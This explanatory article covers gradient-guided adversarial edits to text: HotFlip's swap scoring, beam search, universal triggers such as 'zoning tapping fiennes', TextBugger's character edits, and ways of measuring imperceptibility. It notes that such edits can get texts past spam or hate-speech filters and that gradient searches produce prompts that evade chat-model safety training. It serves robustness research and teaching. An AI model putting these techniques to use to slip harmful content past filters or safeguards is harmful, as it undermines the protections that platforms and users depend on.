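# Gradient-guided adversarial edits to text, and how their imperceptibility is measured

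## What an adversarial text edit is

An adversarial edit is a change to a text that makes a model err but would not change a human reader's answer. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives an example based on a news item about the South African township of Soweto, which "marks its 100th birthday on Tuesday in a mood of optimism". The victim model (the model the edit has to mislead) was a neural network that sorted news into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. It classified the original item as World with 57% probability. Changing one letter, so that "mood" became "mooP", made the model classify the item as Sci/Tech with 95% probability.

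Text classifiers screen for spam, hate speech and fake news, so a writer who finds such an edit can get a text past the filter. Developers look for the same edits to learn where a model is brittle, and sometimes train the model on them. In 2017, Ebrahimi and colleagues used a small network's gradients to help pick the letter, and attacks on larger models still use that idea. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) lists HotFlip beside Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a 2023 attack that uses gradient-guided swaps to write prompts that steer large language models.

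### How a gradient points to an edit

A classifier computes with numbers, so text has to become numbers first. Software splits the text into tokens, the units the model processes. A token is a single character in the HotFlip network, and a word or piece of a word in most current language models. Each token becomes a one-hot vector, a list with one position for each token in the vocabulary, containing a 1 at that token's position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by a table of learned numbers selects one row of the table. That row is the token's embedding, which has 25 numbers in the HotFlip network. Later layers turn the sequence of embeddings into one score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

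The loss measures how wrong the result is. For classification it is usually the log-loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. For the original Soweto item, the loss is −ln 0.57, or about 0.56. With "mooP" in place, the model gives Sci/Tech 95%, so World, the correct class, can have at most 5%, and the loss is at least about 3.0.

A gradient lists how fast the loss would change if each of a set of numbers rose slightly. In training, those numbers are the network's weights, which the training software adjusts to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input, to find changes that raise the loss. The one-hot vectors have a slot for every character of the alphabet at every position in the text, so the gradient has an entry for every possible replacement. The entry for "P" at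 the last letter of "mood" gives the rate at which the loss would grow if the value in that slot rose slightly above zero. One forward and one backward pass through the network produce all the entries, and HotFlip compares them to estimate which single replacement would raise the loss the most.

Computing a model's gradients requires its weights, and an attack with access to them is called a white-box attack. A query-based attack uses only the victim model's outputs and searches by trying edits. One example is Charmer, which Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) present in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*. It puts a blank space at each position in turn, measures how much the loss changes, and then tries every character at the positions where it changed most. An attacker without the victim model's weights can instead compute gradients on a surrogate model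 whose weights are available, and hope that the resulting edits also work on the victim model.

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared gradient-guided token swaps with random ones on six language models, measuring loss as the average log-loss on the next token. They chose random positions in encyclopedia text. At each position, they ran the model on the 50 replacement tokens that the gradient ranked highest and kept the most damaging one. They also put random tokens at the same positions. With up to 5% of tokens changed, the loss of the small model GPT-2 rose from 3.92 to 5.38 under the guided swaps and to 4.81 under the random ones. The guided swaps did more damage in every model, at both 5% and 30%.

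Part of that lead must come from the attack trying 50 candidates when the random control tried only one. When Chan and colleagues cut the list to one token, leaving the choice to the gradient alone, GPT-2's loss at the 30% setting was 8.91, compared with 8.52 for random tokens and 11.03 for the full list of 50. The comparison is rough, because the attack skips any swap that fails to raise the loss, and a list of one may have led to fewer edits. Still, the gradient seems more useful for producing a shortlist than for choosing a token from it. The swaps were also chosen without regard to meaning, so these losses measure damage to the model's performance, not whether a reader would still understand the text.

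### The attacker's problem, written down

The missing condition on the reader enters through a constraint. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, give the standard form, which comes from work on images. Let $x$ be the original text, $y$ its correct label and $h$ the classifier. The attacker wants a text $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \ \ell(x', y; h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(x, x') \le \epsilon.$$

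Here $\ell$ is an adversarial loss, which falls as the model gets closer to a mistake. The function $\rho$ is a perceptibility distance, which approximates how noticeable the change is, and $\epsilon$ is the largest distance the attacker allows. If $\rho$ counts changed characters or words, $\epsilon$ is the edit budget, which Ebrahimi and colleagues set at 10% of the characters.

The log-loss with its sign reversed could serve as $\ell$. Guo and colleagues use the margin loss instead:

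$$\ell_{\text{margin}}(x', y; h) = \max\Big(\phi_h(x')_y - \max_{k \neq y} \phi_h(x')_k + \kappa,\ 0\Big).$$

The symbol $\phi_h(x')_k$ is the score of class $k$ before softmax. The formula subtracts the highest score among the wrong classes from the score of the correct class, adds a margin $\kappa$, and sets negative results to zero. The loss is therefore zero when some wrong class scores at least $\kappa$ higher than the correct class.

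The gap between two scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so we can bound the margin loss for the Soweto item. Before the edit, World had 57% and no rival could have had more than 43%, so World led by at least ln(57/43), about 0.28. With $\kappa = 1$, the margin loss was therefore at least 1.28. After the edit, Sci/Tech led World by at least ln(95/5), about 2.94, so the margin loss was 0 and further edits could not reduce it. The log-loss has no such limit, so an attacker who used it without a separate stopping rule would keep editing after the model was already wrong.

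A second version of the problem turns the limit into a price:

$$\min_{x'} \ \ell(x', y; h) + \lambda \cdot \rho(x, x'), \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

A large $\lambda$ keeps the edited text close to the original, and a small one allows larger changes. A penalty suits gradient descent, which handles a sum of smooth functions more easily than a hard constraint. However, the penalty discourages large changes but doesn't rule them out, so someone has to inspect the result.

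### Why text is harder than images

The method works easily on images because an image is already a grid of numbers. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shift every number in the image by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. A shift of 0.007 changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph. That shift is the size of the smallest bit in an ordinary 8-bit image, and people can't see it.

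Such tiny shifts work because their effects add up across many inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues show that in a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, shifting each input by at most $\epsilon$ can move the score by as much as $\epsilon m n$. GoogLeNet takes in about 150,000 numbers per picture. In a linear model with that many inputs, shifts of 0.007 could move the score by roughly a thousand times the average weight size.

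Text is discrete, so an attacker cannot change a character slightly. A vector with 0.98 at "d" and 0.02 at "P" does not correspond to any character that someone could type. The gradient describes an infinitesimal change, but the attacker has to make a whole substitution. HotFlip uses the gradient to estimate the effect of the full swap. Guo and colleagues optimise mixtures of tokens (a continuous relaxation), then draw real tokens from the final mixture.

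Trying every possible edit also becomes impractical. The Soweto sentence has 98 characters. With the 95 printable characters of a standard keyboard, a formula from Abad Rocamora and colleagues puts the number of texts within one insertion, deletion or replacement at no more than about 19,000. That limit rises to about 360 million for two edits and nearly seven trillion for three. Lei and colleagues proved in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) that choosing the best set of up to $m$ replacements is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. This is true even for some convex classifiers, for which continuous optimisation is usually easy. However, this worst-case result does not guarantee that any particular model is hard to attack. The same paper shows that for some text classifiers, under simplifying assumptions,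 adding the best edit one at a time achieves at least 63% of the best possible effect.

The other difficulty is the distance $\rho$. For images, researchers can measure the largest change to any pixel and make it as small as they like. Text has no agreed equivalent. Guo and colleagues give the example of inserting "not", a single-token edit that can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review is also one edit, but the classifier should change its answer. Counting edits works reasonably well for misspellings, which readers can mentally correct. For whole words, attackers usually use embedding similarity, which also has flaws.

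### Characters, tokens, sentence structure

*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) divides attacks into the usual three levels of character, word and sentence, because characters form words and words form sentences. A shortened version of the Soweto sentence illustrates each level. Only "mooP" comes from an experiment; the other two edits are illustrations and may not mislead a classifier.

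| Level | What the attacker changes | Edited sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Soweto marks its 100th birthday in a mood of optimism. |
| Character | Single characters: replaces, inserts, deletes or swaps them | Soweto marks its 100th birthday in a mooP of optimism. |
| Token | Whole words or word pieces, often for synonyms | Soweto marks its 100th birthday in a spirit of optimism. |
| Sentence structure | Word order, clauses or phrasing, with the meaning kept | In a mood of optimism, Soweto marks its 100th birthday. |

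The levels are harder to separate in a model than in their definitions. In the HotFlip network, characters are tokens, so the gradient applies directly to characters. A model that reads word pieces may well split "mooP" differently from "mood", in which case changing one character replaces several tokens at once. Gradients over that model's vocabulary are of little help in choosing which character to change, which is one reason Charmer doesn't use them.

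Usage varies most for sentence-level attacks. Huq and Pervin (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*, describe them as the insertion of new sentences and add that nobody had explored any other kind. That was already out of date, because Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, list paraphrase attacks going back to 2017. More recent work such as *Modeling the Attack* (2025) focuses mainly on paraphrase, but also includes changing tense and splitting, fusing or reordering sentences. The table's definition excludes inserted sentences because they leave the structure of the original unchanged.

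### What "imperceptible" has to cover

Two different texts can always be told apart, as Morris and colleagues point out. Anyone who compares "mood" with "mooP" can see the difference. For text, "imperceptible" therefore has to mean something weaker, and writers have used it to cover at least three properties.

Closeness is the distance between the edited text and the original, which software can compute, for instance by counting changed characters. Validity and naturalness depend on readers' judgments. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, call an edited text valid if people see in it the same property that the classifier is supposed to detect, which in classification means the same label. They call it natural if people believe a human wrote it.

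"MooP" is as close to the original as an edit can be. It is almost certainly valid too, since the item is still world news. Its naturalness is doubtful because a capital at the end of a word is an unusual typo, and a careful reader would notice it.

Morris and colleagues use a line of Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", to show that an edit can preserve some of the properties and not others. Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" changes one word and leaves a natural sentence with a different meaning. Writing "5umm3r's" and misspelling "compare" changes many characters, and a patient reader can still recover the line, but anyone would see that it had been altered. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the grammar and the meaning, and looks suspicious only to someone who knows that Shakespeare never wrote "gonna".

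An edit can preserve a text's meaning and still change its correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Gain*, raise a related problem for any fixed limit on distance. If a review is borderline between two sentiments, a very small edit may change its sentiment, and the model should then change its output.

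Henderson and colleagues also report an objection to defining adversarial examples by human perception. If an adversarial example is by definition something that people get right, then people can never be fooled by one, but there is some evidence that they are. This objection matters little in practice for classifying news or reviews, because human labels are the only standard of correctness available.

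Edits that fool a classifier can still change how people label a text, or look altered to them. Dyrmishi and colleagues showed people texts that had fooled a classifier, produced by nine word-replacement attacks. Participants gave 28.14% of these texts a label other than the original, compared with 11.22% of unedited texts, and judged 60.3% of the edited texts to be computer-altered. How much this matters depends on who is reading. Morris and colleagues note that a sentence may pass in a small child's homework but look wrong in an academic paper, and that people who download a pirated PDF know it has been altered and do not care as long as they can read it.

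## Estimating an edit's effect from the gradient

An attacker has to find an edit that misleads the model before anyone can test whether readers notice it. HotFlip ranks possible single-character swaps by the change in loss that the gradient predicts for each. The same derivation applies whether a model takes characters, words or pieces of words as input.

### Scoring one swap

Suppose position $i$ holds token $a$ and the attacker is considering replacing it with token $b$. In one-hot form, the swap adds a vector $v$ to the input, with −1 in position $i$'s slot for $a$, +1 in its slot for $b$, and 0 everywhere else.

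When an input changes by a small amount, the loss $J$ changes by roughly the gradient times that amount, multiplied entry by entry and added up. Only two entries of $v$ differ from zero, so the sum has two terms:

$$J(x+v) - J(x) \ \approx\ \nabla_x J \cdot v \ =\ \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}.$$

Here $x_i^{(b)}$ is the slot for token $b$ at position $i$. The right-hand side is the first-order estimate, and Ebrahimi and colleagues choose the position and replacement that maximize it.

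Subtracting the entry for $a$ doesn't change which candidate ranks first at a given position, because that entry is the same for every candidate there. The subtraction matters when the attacker compares positions. Suppose a replacement has an entry of 0.9 and the current token has 0.8, so the estimated gain is 0.1. A replacement at another position with an entry of 0.5 is a better choice if the current token there has −0.3, because the estimated gain is 0.8.

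An equivalent formula uses embeddings. Let $e_a$ and $e_b$ be the embeddings of the two tokens, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$. The network multiplies the one-hot vector by the embedding table, so raising the slot for $b$ slightly adds a little of $e_b$ to the embedding. By the chain rule, the gradient entry for $b$ is the dot product of $e_b$ and $g$: the products of their matching numbers, added up. The same holds for $a$, and subtracting gives

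$$\Delta J \ \approx\ g \cdot (e_b - e_a).$$

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) uses this version. It scores the whole vocabulary at a position with one dot product per token, which takes less compute than a single forward pass through any of the models it attacks. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies the same formula to a model's written reasoning to find swaps that make the text less useful for training another model.

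### Where the estimate goes wrong

In a simplified example where embeddings have only two numbers, the current token has the embedding (1, 0) and the gradient there is (0.5, −1.0). Candidate B has the embedding (2, −0.5), so swapping it in changes the embedding by (1, −0.5), and the estimate is 0.5 × 1 + (−1.0) × (−0.5) = 1.0. Candidate C has the embedding (1.2, −0.2), which is a change of (0.2, −0.2), and its estimate is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so HotFlip's rule picks B.

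The estimate assumes that the loss rises at a constant rate all the way to the new token. If the loss instead curves downwards, the true change is smaller than the estimate, for example by the square of the distance moved.

| Candidate | Move | Estimated change | Squared distance | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (1, −0.5) | +1.0 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| C | (0.2, −0.2) | +0.3 | 0.08 | +0.22 |

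B lowers the loss, so the model becomes more confident in the correct answer, while C would have raised the loss. The gradient pointed in the right direction. Moving 40% of the way towards B would raise the loss by 0.2, but the gain shrinks beyond that point and disappears at 80%. No token lies at the 40% point, so the attacker has to move all the way to B or not move at all.

Curvature causes larger errors as the jump gets longer, because the linear term grows in proportion to the distance while the curvature term grows with its square. The rule also tends to favour long jumps, since a longer move in the same direction gets a higher score. The top of the ranking can therefore contain some of the least reliable estimates. Curvature in the other direction makes the score of a good swap too low, so the attacker overlooks it.

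The usual remedy is to run the model on the few best-ranked candidates. In the example, two forward passes are enough to show that C beats B. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) uses gradients to choose words for tampered training examples, and notes that the approximation "may be loose". Its attack therefore tries each of the 50 best-ranked tokens at a position and measures the loss. This corrects the order among the tokens tested, but can't recover a good token that the gradient ranked too low to be tested.

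### How well gradients rank real tokens

How long the candidate list should be depends on how noisy the ranking is. Chan and colleagues tested lengths from one to 100 on GPT-2, with up to 30% of tokens changed. The loss rose from 8.91 with one candidate to 11.65 with 100, and roughly a third of that increase came from the first four extra candidates. Those four added about 0.22 each on average, compared with about 0.01 each when the list grew from 50 to 100. The researchers chose a length of 50 as a compromise between damage and computing time.

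The advantage of guided swaps over random ones also varied between models. At the 30% setting, it was between 1.5 and 2.5 units of loss on four sizes of GPT-2 and about 1.2 on two newer Qwen2.5 models. At 5%, it was between 0.5 and 0.7 on all six models. The two families' losses are hard to compare because they split text into tokens differently. The smaller advantage on Qwen2.5 therefore may not mean that its gradients are less useful for choosing swaps.

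Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, examined how the gradient ranks replacement tokens. They were searching for text that strongly activates a chosen feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. A feature here is a direction in the model's internal activity that tends to go with one kind of text. They estimated each replacement's effect as HotFlip does, but with the feature's activation in place of the classification loss. For 50 features, they took texts from earlier searches, drew replacements from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest, and checked which ones actually increased the activation.

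Within those 1,024 tokens, swapping in a token near the bottom of the ranking helped almost as often as swapping in one near the top. But the highest-ranked tokens tended to produce larger improvements and accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. This would explain why GPT-2's loss barely exceeded the random result when Chan and colleagues allowed one candidate, and rose so much when they allowed 50. Only a few highly ranked tokens are very good, so the attack has to try a number of them to find one.

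Cardoso and colleagues also sampled replacement tokens without using the gradient. When they sampled from the entire vocabulary, improvements were more common among tokens with good gradient scores, so the ranking is informative. When they sampled tokens with high probability under the model at that position, some improvements came from the very bottom of the gradient ranking. Most of these were punctuation and formatting tokens, which an attack that uses the gradient to choose its candidates would never try.

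In a separate comparison on 486 features, a gradient-guided search reached a higher activation than a gradient-free one 56.4% of the time. The gradient-free search built its text by repeatedly adding tokens to which the model assigned high probability. The guided search did better on features in the early layers but slightly worse on those in the last layers. Overall, the gradient gave a modest advantage, although activating a feature is a different task from making a classifier err. All the models in these two studies have fewer than three billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the ranking holds in much larger ones.

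### Searching for several edits

One swap is often not enough to change the model's answer. The simplest extension is greedy search, which applies the best swap, computes a new gradient on the edited text, and repeats until the model makes a mistake or the edit budget runs out. Each step needs a new gradient because each edit changes the effect of the others. When Ebrahimi and colleagues generate examples for training, they save time by applying all the top-ranked flips from a single backward pass at once.

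Greedy search can choose a first edit that leads to a worse final result. Suppose that edit X raises the loss by 0.5 and edit Y by 0.4, but the best follow-up to X adds only 0.1 while the best follow-up to Y adds 0.4. Greedy search chooses X and raises the loss by 0.6 in total, when starting with Y would have raised it by 0.8. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the $b$ most promising partly edited texts at each step instead of only one. With $b = 2$, it would keep both X and Y after the first step and find the better pair after the second.

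HotFlip ranks a sequence of edits by adding up the estimates, each taken on the text as it stood before that edit. If $v_k$ is the swap vector of the $k$-th edit and $x_{k-1}$ is the text just before it, a sequence of $r$ edits scores

$$\sum_{k=1}^{r} \nabla_x J(x_{k-1}) \cdot v_k,$$

with $x_0$ as the original text. In the news experiment, beam search misled the classifier more often than greedy search did, especially when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only confident errors. The score is still a sum of predictions, so errors in the individual estimates can accumulate. Wallace and colleagues avoid this by ranking the sequences in their beam by the loss they measure.

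Estimating the effect of edits from the gradient takes far less computation than an exhaustive search, which measures the loss for every possible replacement. With a beam of width $b$ and a budget of $r$ edits, HotFlip needs on the order of $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. An exhaustive search runs the model on $L \times |V|$ edited texts for each member of the beam at each step, where $L$ is the length of the text and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, for a total of about $brL|V|$ forward passes. For a beam of 10, five edits, a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, HotFlip needs about 50 passes of each kind, while an exhaustive search needs about 700,000 forward passes.

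Even those 700,000 passes cover only the sequences that the beam keeps. There are about 4 × 10¹⁸ ways to replace exactly five characters in such a text. Measuring the loss of 50 candidates for each beam member at each step would add about 2,500 forward passes to the gradient method, which is still less than 1% of the 700,000.

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, timed a word-level HotFlip against TextFooler, a query-based attack that removes each word in turn to find which ones matter. On restaurant reviews averaging 34 words, HotFlip took 0.3 seconds per text and TextFooler took 1.0 seconds. On reviews averaging 82 words, HotFlip took 0.6 seconds and TextFooler took 8.0 seconds. TextFooler has more words to test in a longer text, while a single backward pass still covers every position. These times come from small recurrent classifiers, and both methods would take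 longer on a large model.

More computation doesn't guarantee a good result, because a search that always keeps the best swap can get stuck at a text that no single swap improves. Cardoso and colleagues ran a gradient-guided search several times from the same starting texts, with random choices of position and candidate. The best and worst final activations typically differed by about a fifth of the highest activation they had on record for ordinary text. One failed run is therefore weak evidence that no adversarial edit exists.

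### Moving embeddings and rounding to a token

Some early attacks stayed closer to the method for images, which shifts every number in the input along the gradient. *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (2017) applied such a shift to the characters of a text describing a motorcycle. The classifier changed its label from "Means of Transportation" to "Company", but the altered text was unreadable.

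Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, had worked with word embeddings instead. They attacked a recurrent network that labelled film reviews as positive or negative, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, each embedded as 128 numbers. For a given word, the gradient shows whether each of the 128 numbers should go up or down to weaken the model's current answer. The attack then searches the dictionary for the word whose embedding, compared with the original word's, best matches this pattern of increases and decreases.

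This made the network misclassify all 2,000 training reviews, with an average of 9.18 words changed per review of about 71 words on average. Nothing kept the edits grammatical, and one turned "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" into a sentence beginning "Excellent wouldn't rent". Matching signs also ignores the size of the move. In the two-number example, B and C both raise the first number and lower the second, which matches the gradient's signs, so the rule cannot distinguish them even though only C raises the loss.

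Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods*, moved the embeddings freely, as if they were pixels, and then replaced each one with the nearest embedding of a real word. They reported producing high-quality texts that differed from the originals by only a few words. They withdrew the paper two days after posting it, saying it lacked "some crucial details", so the claim needs support from other work.

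The weak point is the rounding. The two-number example, with the same curved loss, shows what can happen when an attack moves the original embedding by some multiple of the gradient and then takes the nearest token:

| Step | Embedding after the step | Change in loss before rounding | Nearest token | Change in loss after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × gradient | (1.05, −0.10) | +0.11 | Original | 0 |
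| 0.5 × gradient | (1.25, −0.50) | +0.31 | C | +0.22 |
| 0.9 × gradient | (1.45, −0.90) | +0.11 | B | −0.25 |

All three steps raise the loss if the embedding can take any value. After rounding, the shortest step has no effect because the nearest token is still the original one, and the longest step lands on a token that lowers the loss. Only the middle step still raises the loss, and an attacker can't know its length in advance. Nearest-neighbour search uses only distance, so with a real vocabulary it may also return a word in quite a different direction from the gradient.

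Xu and colleagues tested the approach on short restaurant reviews, adjusting the attacks so that each reduced the classifier's accuracy to roughly the same level. They used BLEU, a word-overlap score that reaches 100 for identical texts, to measure how much of the original wording remained. The results below are for a recurrent classifier that was 96.8% accurate before the attacks. FGM, FGVM and DeepFool are image methods adapted to text by rounding to the nearest word. TYC also rounds, but then swaps in the rounded words one at a time.

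| Attack | Choice of words | Accuracy under attack | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | Moves all embeddings, then rounds | 88.7% | 15.4 |
| FGVM | Moves all embeddings, then rounds | 83.9% | 7.6 |
| DeepFool | Moves all embeddings, then rounds | 86.8% | 13.4 |
| TYC | Rounds, then swaps words in one at a time | 83.8% | 48.3 |
| HotFlip | Scores swaps between real words | 80.3% | 85.6 |

HotFlip did the most damage of the five attacks and kept by far the most of the original text. Part of its advantage comes from changing fewer words, since Xu and colleagues limited it to seven, while the first three attacks move every word at once. Judging by TYC's score, swapping words individually recovers about half of the lost overlap. The remaining 37-point gap between TYC and HotFlip is consistent with nearest-word rounding picking poor replacements, though the two attacks also differ in other ways.

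The same experiments show the problem with step length. Against a convolutional classifier, a weak setting of FGVM left the text almost intact, with a BLEU score of 89.0, but lowered accuracy only from 94.3% to 93.4%. A setting strong enough to lower accuracy to 82.6% cut the BLEU score to 20.6. Small steps presumably round back to the original words, and steps long enough to reach new words change many at once. Xu and colleagues conclude that mapping moved embeddings directly back to words does not work.

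*Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) partly fixes this by letting embeddings move only in directions that lead to real words. The attack finds the word whose embedding moved most and replaces it with the word it was moving towards. In one review, replacing "this" with "that" changed the model's answer from negative to positive. Earlier methods that didn't restrict movement rarely produced usable texts in the same test. HotFlip goes further by considering only complete moves from one real token to another, so it needs no rounding and its errors all come from the length of the jump.

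### Universal triggers

Nothing in the estimate requires the edit to be small or hard to notice. Wallace and colleagues used it to find universal triggers: short strings of tokens that push a model towards a chosen wrong answer when placed in front of almost any input. Where HotFlip raises the loss for the correct label on one text, a trigger search lowers the average loss for a target label $\tilde{y}$ over a whole dataset:

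$$\min_{t} \ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[J(\tilde{y}, f(t; x))\big],$$

where $f(t; x)$ is the model's output on the trigger $t$ followed by the text $x$. The search starts from a filler such as "the the the" and averages the gradient over a batch of texts. It uses the embedding formula to list promising replacements for each trigger word, then runs a beam search from left to right. Wallace and colleagues also tried moving the embeddings by gradient descent, and found that the linear estimate converged faster.

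For a film-review classifier, the search found the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding these three words to the start of positive reviews lowered the model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger lowered it to 46%, and a ten-word trigger to 13%. The search had to exclude words that express sentiment, because it could otherwise have found triggers such as "amazing" that change the opinion a review expresses.

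Anyone reading the review would notice such a trigger. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) attributes the nonsense to the search, which updates each word of a trigger separately. The objective also contains no term that rewards readable text. Cardoso and colleagues describe gradient-guided searches for prompts that get past a chat model's safety training, and these also usually produce gibberish. In exchange, the attacker gets a reusable trigger. Once someone with access to a model's weights has run the search, other people can add the trigger to new texts without computing anything.

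Triggers may also work on models that were not used to find them. Wallace and colleagues attacked models that decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. They used the gradients of two such models to find the trigger "nobody". Adding it to the start of the hypothesis cut a third model's accuracy from 90.88% to 0.50% on pairs where the original hypothesis followed from the premise. They link these trigger words to known biases in the dataset, which would help to explain why the triggers work across models. This is a less clear example of an adversarial edit, because a person who reads the added "nobody" might also decide that the hypothesis no longer follows from the premise.

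## Character edits

Readers can usually work out a misspelled word, so changing characters is an obvious way to mislead a model without changing the meaning. The flip score covers replacements, but typing errors also include missing and extra letters. Ebrahimi and colleagues use the same gradient to score these deletions and insertions too.

### Insertions and deletions as runs of flips

Their network gives every word the same number of character slots and fills the unused ones with padding. Inserting a letter moves all the later letters of the word one slot to the right. In the network's input, this amounts to a replacement in the slot that receives the new letter, plus a replacement in each slot after it. HotFlip can therefore score an insertion by adding up flip scores. If $c_k$ is the character in slot $k$, inserting $b$ at slot $j$ of a word with $n$ slots has the estimated effect

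$$\left(\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_j^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_j^{(c_j)}}\right) + \sum_{k=j+1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_k^{(c_{k-1})}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_k^{(c_k)}}\right).$$

A slot that keeps the same character contributes zero, so most of the padding drops out. Deletions work the same way, with the letters moving left. The number of flips, $N$, depends on the kind of edit and where it falls in the word:

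| Edit | Flips | $N$ | $\sqrt{2N}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "talk" to "taln" | k→n | 1 | 1.41 |
| "you" to "yoTu" | u→T, padding→u | 2 | 2.00 |
| "lowered" to "owered" | l→o, o→w, w→e, e→r, r→e, e→d, d→padding | 7 | 3.74 |

Each flip puts one −1 and one +1 into the vector that represents the edit. $N$ flips produce $2N$ such entries, so the vector's length is $\sqrt{2N}$, and Ebrahimi and colleagues divide the score by it. Otherwise, a deletion near the start of a long word could rank first simply because its score has more terms. If the flip in "taln" has an estimated gain of 1.0 and the deletion in "owered" has a total of 1.5, their scores after division are 0.71 and 0.40, so the flip ranks first.

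The divided score measures the rise in loss per unit of distance rather than the total rise. This is a debatable way to choose edits under a fixed limit, because a reader of "owered" sees one missing letter no matter how many slots have changed. But it lowers the scores of some of the least reliable estimates, because curvature distorts estimates most over long distances, such as a seven-slot change. In the main experiment, about 80% of the edits the attack chose were flips, and deletions outnumbered insertions by two to one.

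### The AG News experiment

The experiment used AG News, which has 120,000 training and 7,600 test items in the same four classes as the Soweto example. The victim model was a CharCNN-LSTM. Its convolutional network builds a representation of each word from the word's characters, using 1,000 filters that each cover six characters. A two-layer recurrent network then processes those representations in order.

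Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a tenth of the test set using beam search with a beam width of 10, changing at most 10% of the characters in each item. They counted an attack as successful only if the model's confidence in a wrong class reached a chosen threshold. Even at a threshold of 0.9, beam search succeeded on more than 90% of the items. At 0.5, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. That would be about four characters in the 98-character Soweto item, so the attack did better than average in the "mooP" example, which needed only one. An attack that tried random character changes and kept the most damaging ones did much worse.

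The attack could not turn a word into another word in the model's vocabulary. This ruled out changing "mood" to "moon", which a reader might accept as the intended word. As a result, nearly every edit left a visible misspelling that a spelling corrector could detect.

To see why so few characters are enough, Ebrahimi and colleagues took the network's representation of some edited words and looked up the nearest words in the vocabulary:

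| Edit | Some of the nearest words after the edit |
|---|---|
| "past" to "pas!t" | pasturing, pasture, pastor |
| "talk" to "taln" | tall, tale, tales |
| "local" to "loral" | moral, coral, morals |
| "you" to "yoTu" | Tutu, Hutu, Turku |
| "actor" to "actr" | act, acting, actress |

A model that looks up whole words would treat "taln" as unknown, but a character network computes a representation for any string. Strings with similar spellings tend to get similar representations even when their meanings are unrelated. A filter six characters wide also covers all of a short word, so one changed letter affects most of what the filters respond to. The later layers then receive a representation closer to that of "moral" than to that of "local". Ebrahimi and colleagues picked these examples because the original word was missing from the altered word's five nearest neighbours, so the table shows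 how much one character can change a word's representation but not how often changes that large occur.

### What subword tokenisers changed

Most language models since BERT, which Google released in 2018, read pieces of words instead of characters. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*, show what a typo does to BERT's tokeniser:

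| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| boston | boston |
| bosfon | bo, ##sf, ##on |

The mark ## means that a piece attaches to the one before it. BERT's tokeniser has "boston" as a single entry in its vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. It has no entry for "bosfon", so it splits that word into three shorter pieces.

The gradient at the position of "boston" has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, so it can be used to estimate the effect of writing "london" instead. It has no entry for "bosfon", which is not a token, and none for changing the "t" to an "f", because the model doesn't receive the letters separately. An attacker could try to copy HotFlip's treatment of insertions by replacing "boston" with "bo", putting "##sf" and "##on" in the next two positions, and moving every later token two places to the right. But the flips would continue to the end of the text, and the first-order estimate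 would have to hold over a very large change. The attacker would also have to run every candidate spelling through the tokeniser first.

### Finding the word first

One response is to use the gradient only to choose the word. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, had already built an attack this way, against models that look up whole words. Its white-box version computes, for each word $x_i$, the derivative of the model's confidence in the correct class:

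$$C_{x_i} = \frac{\partial F_y(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

It sorts the words by this score and works down the list. For each word it generates five candidate changes, runs the model on each, and keeps the one that lowers the confidence most. The word "foolish" gives these candidates:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Insert a space | f oolish |
| Delete a letter | folish |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | fooilsh |
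| Replace a letter with a similar-looking or nearby one | fo0lish |
| Replace the word with a close neighbour in meaning | silly |

Deletions and swaps leave a word's first and last letters in place. The attack inserts a space only into words of fewer than six letters, because a longer word might split into two real ones. It stops once the label changes, and fails if the edited text's sentence embedding becomes too dissimilar from the original's.

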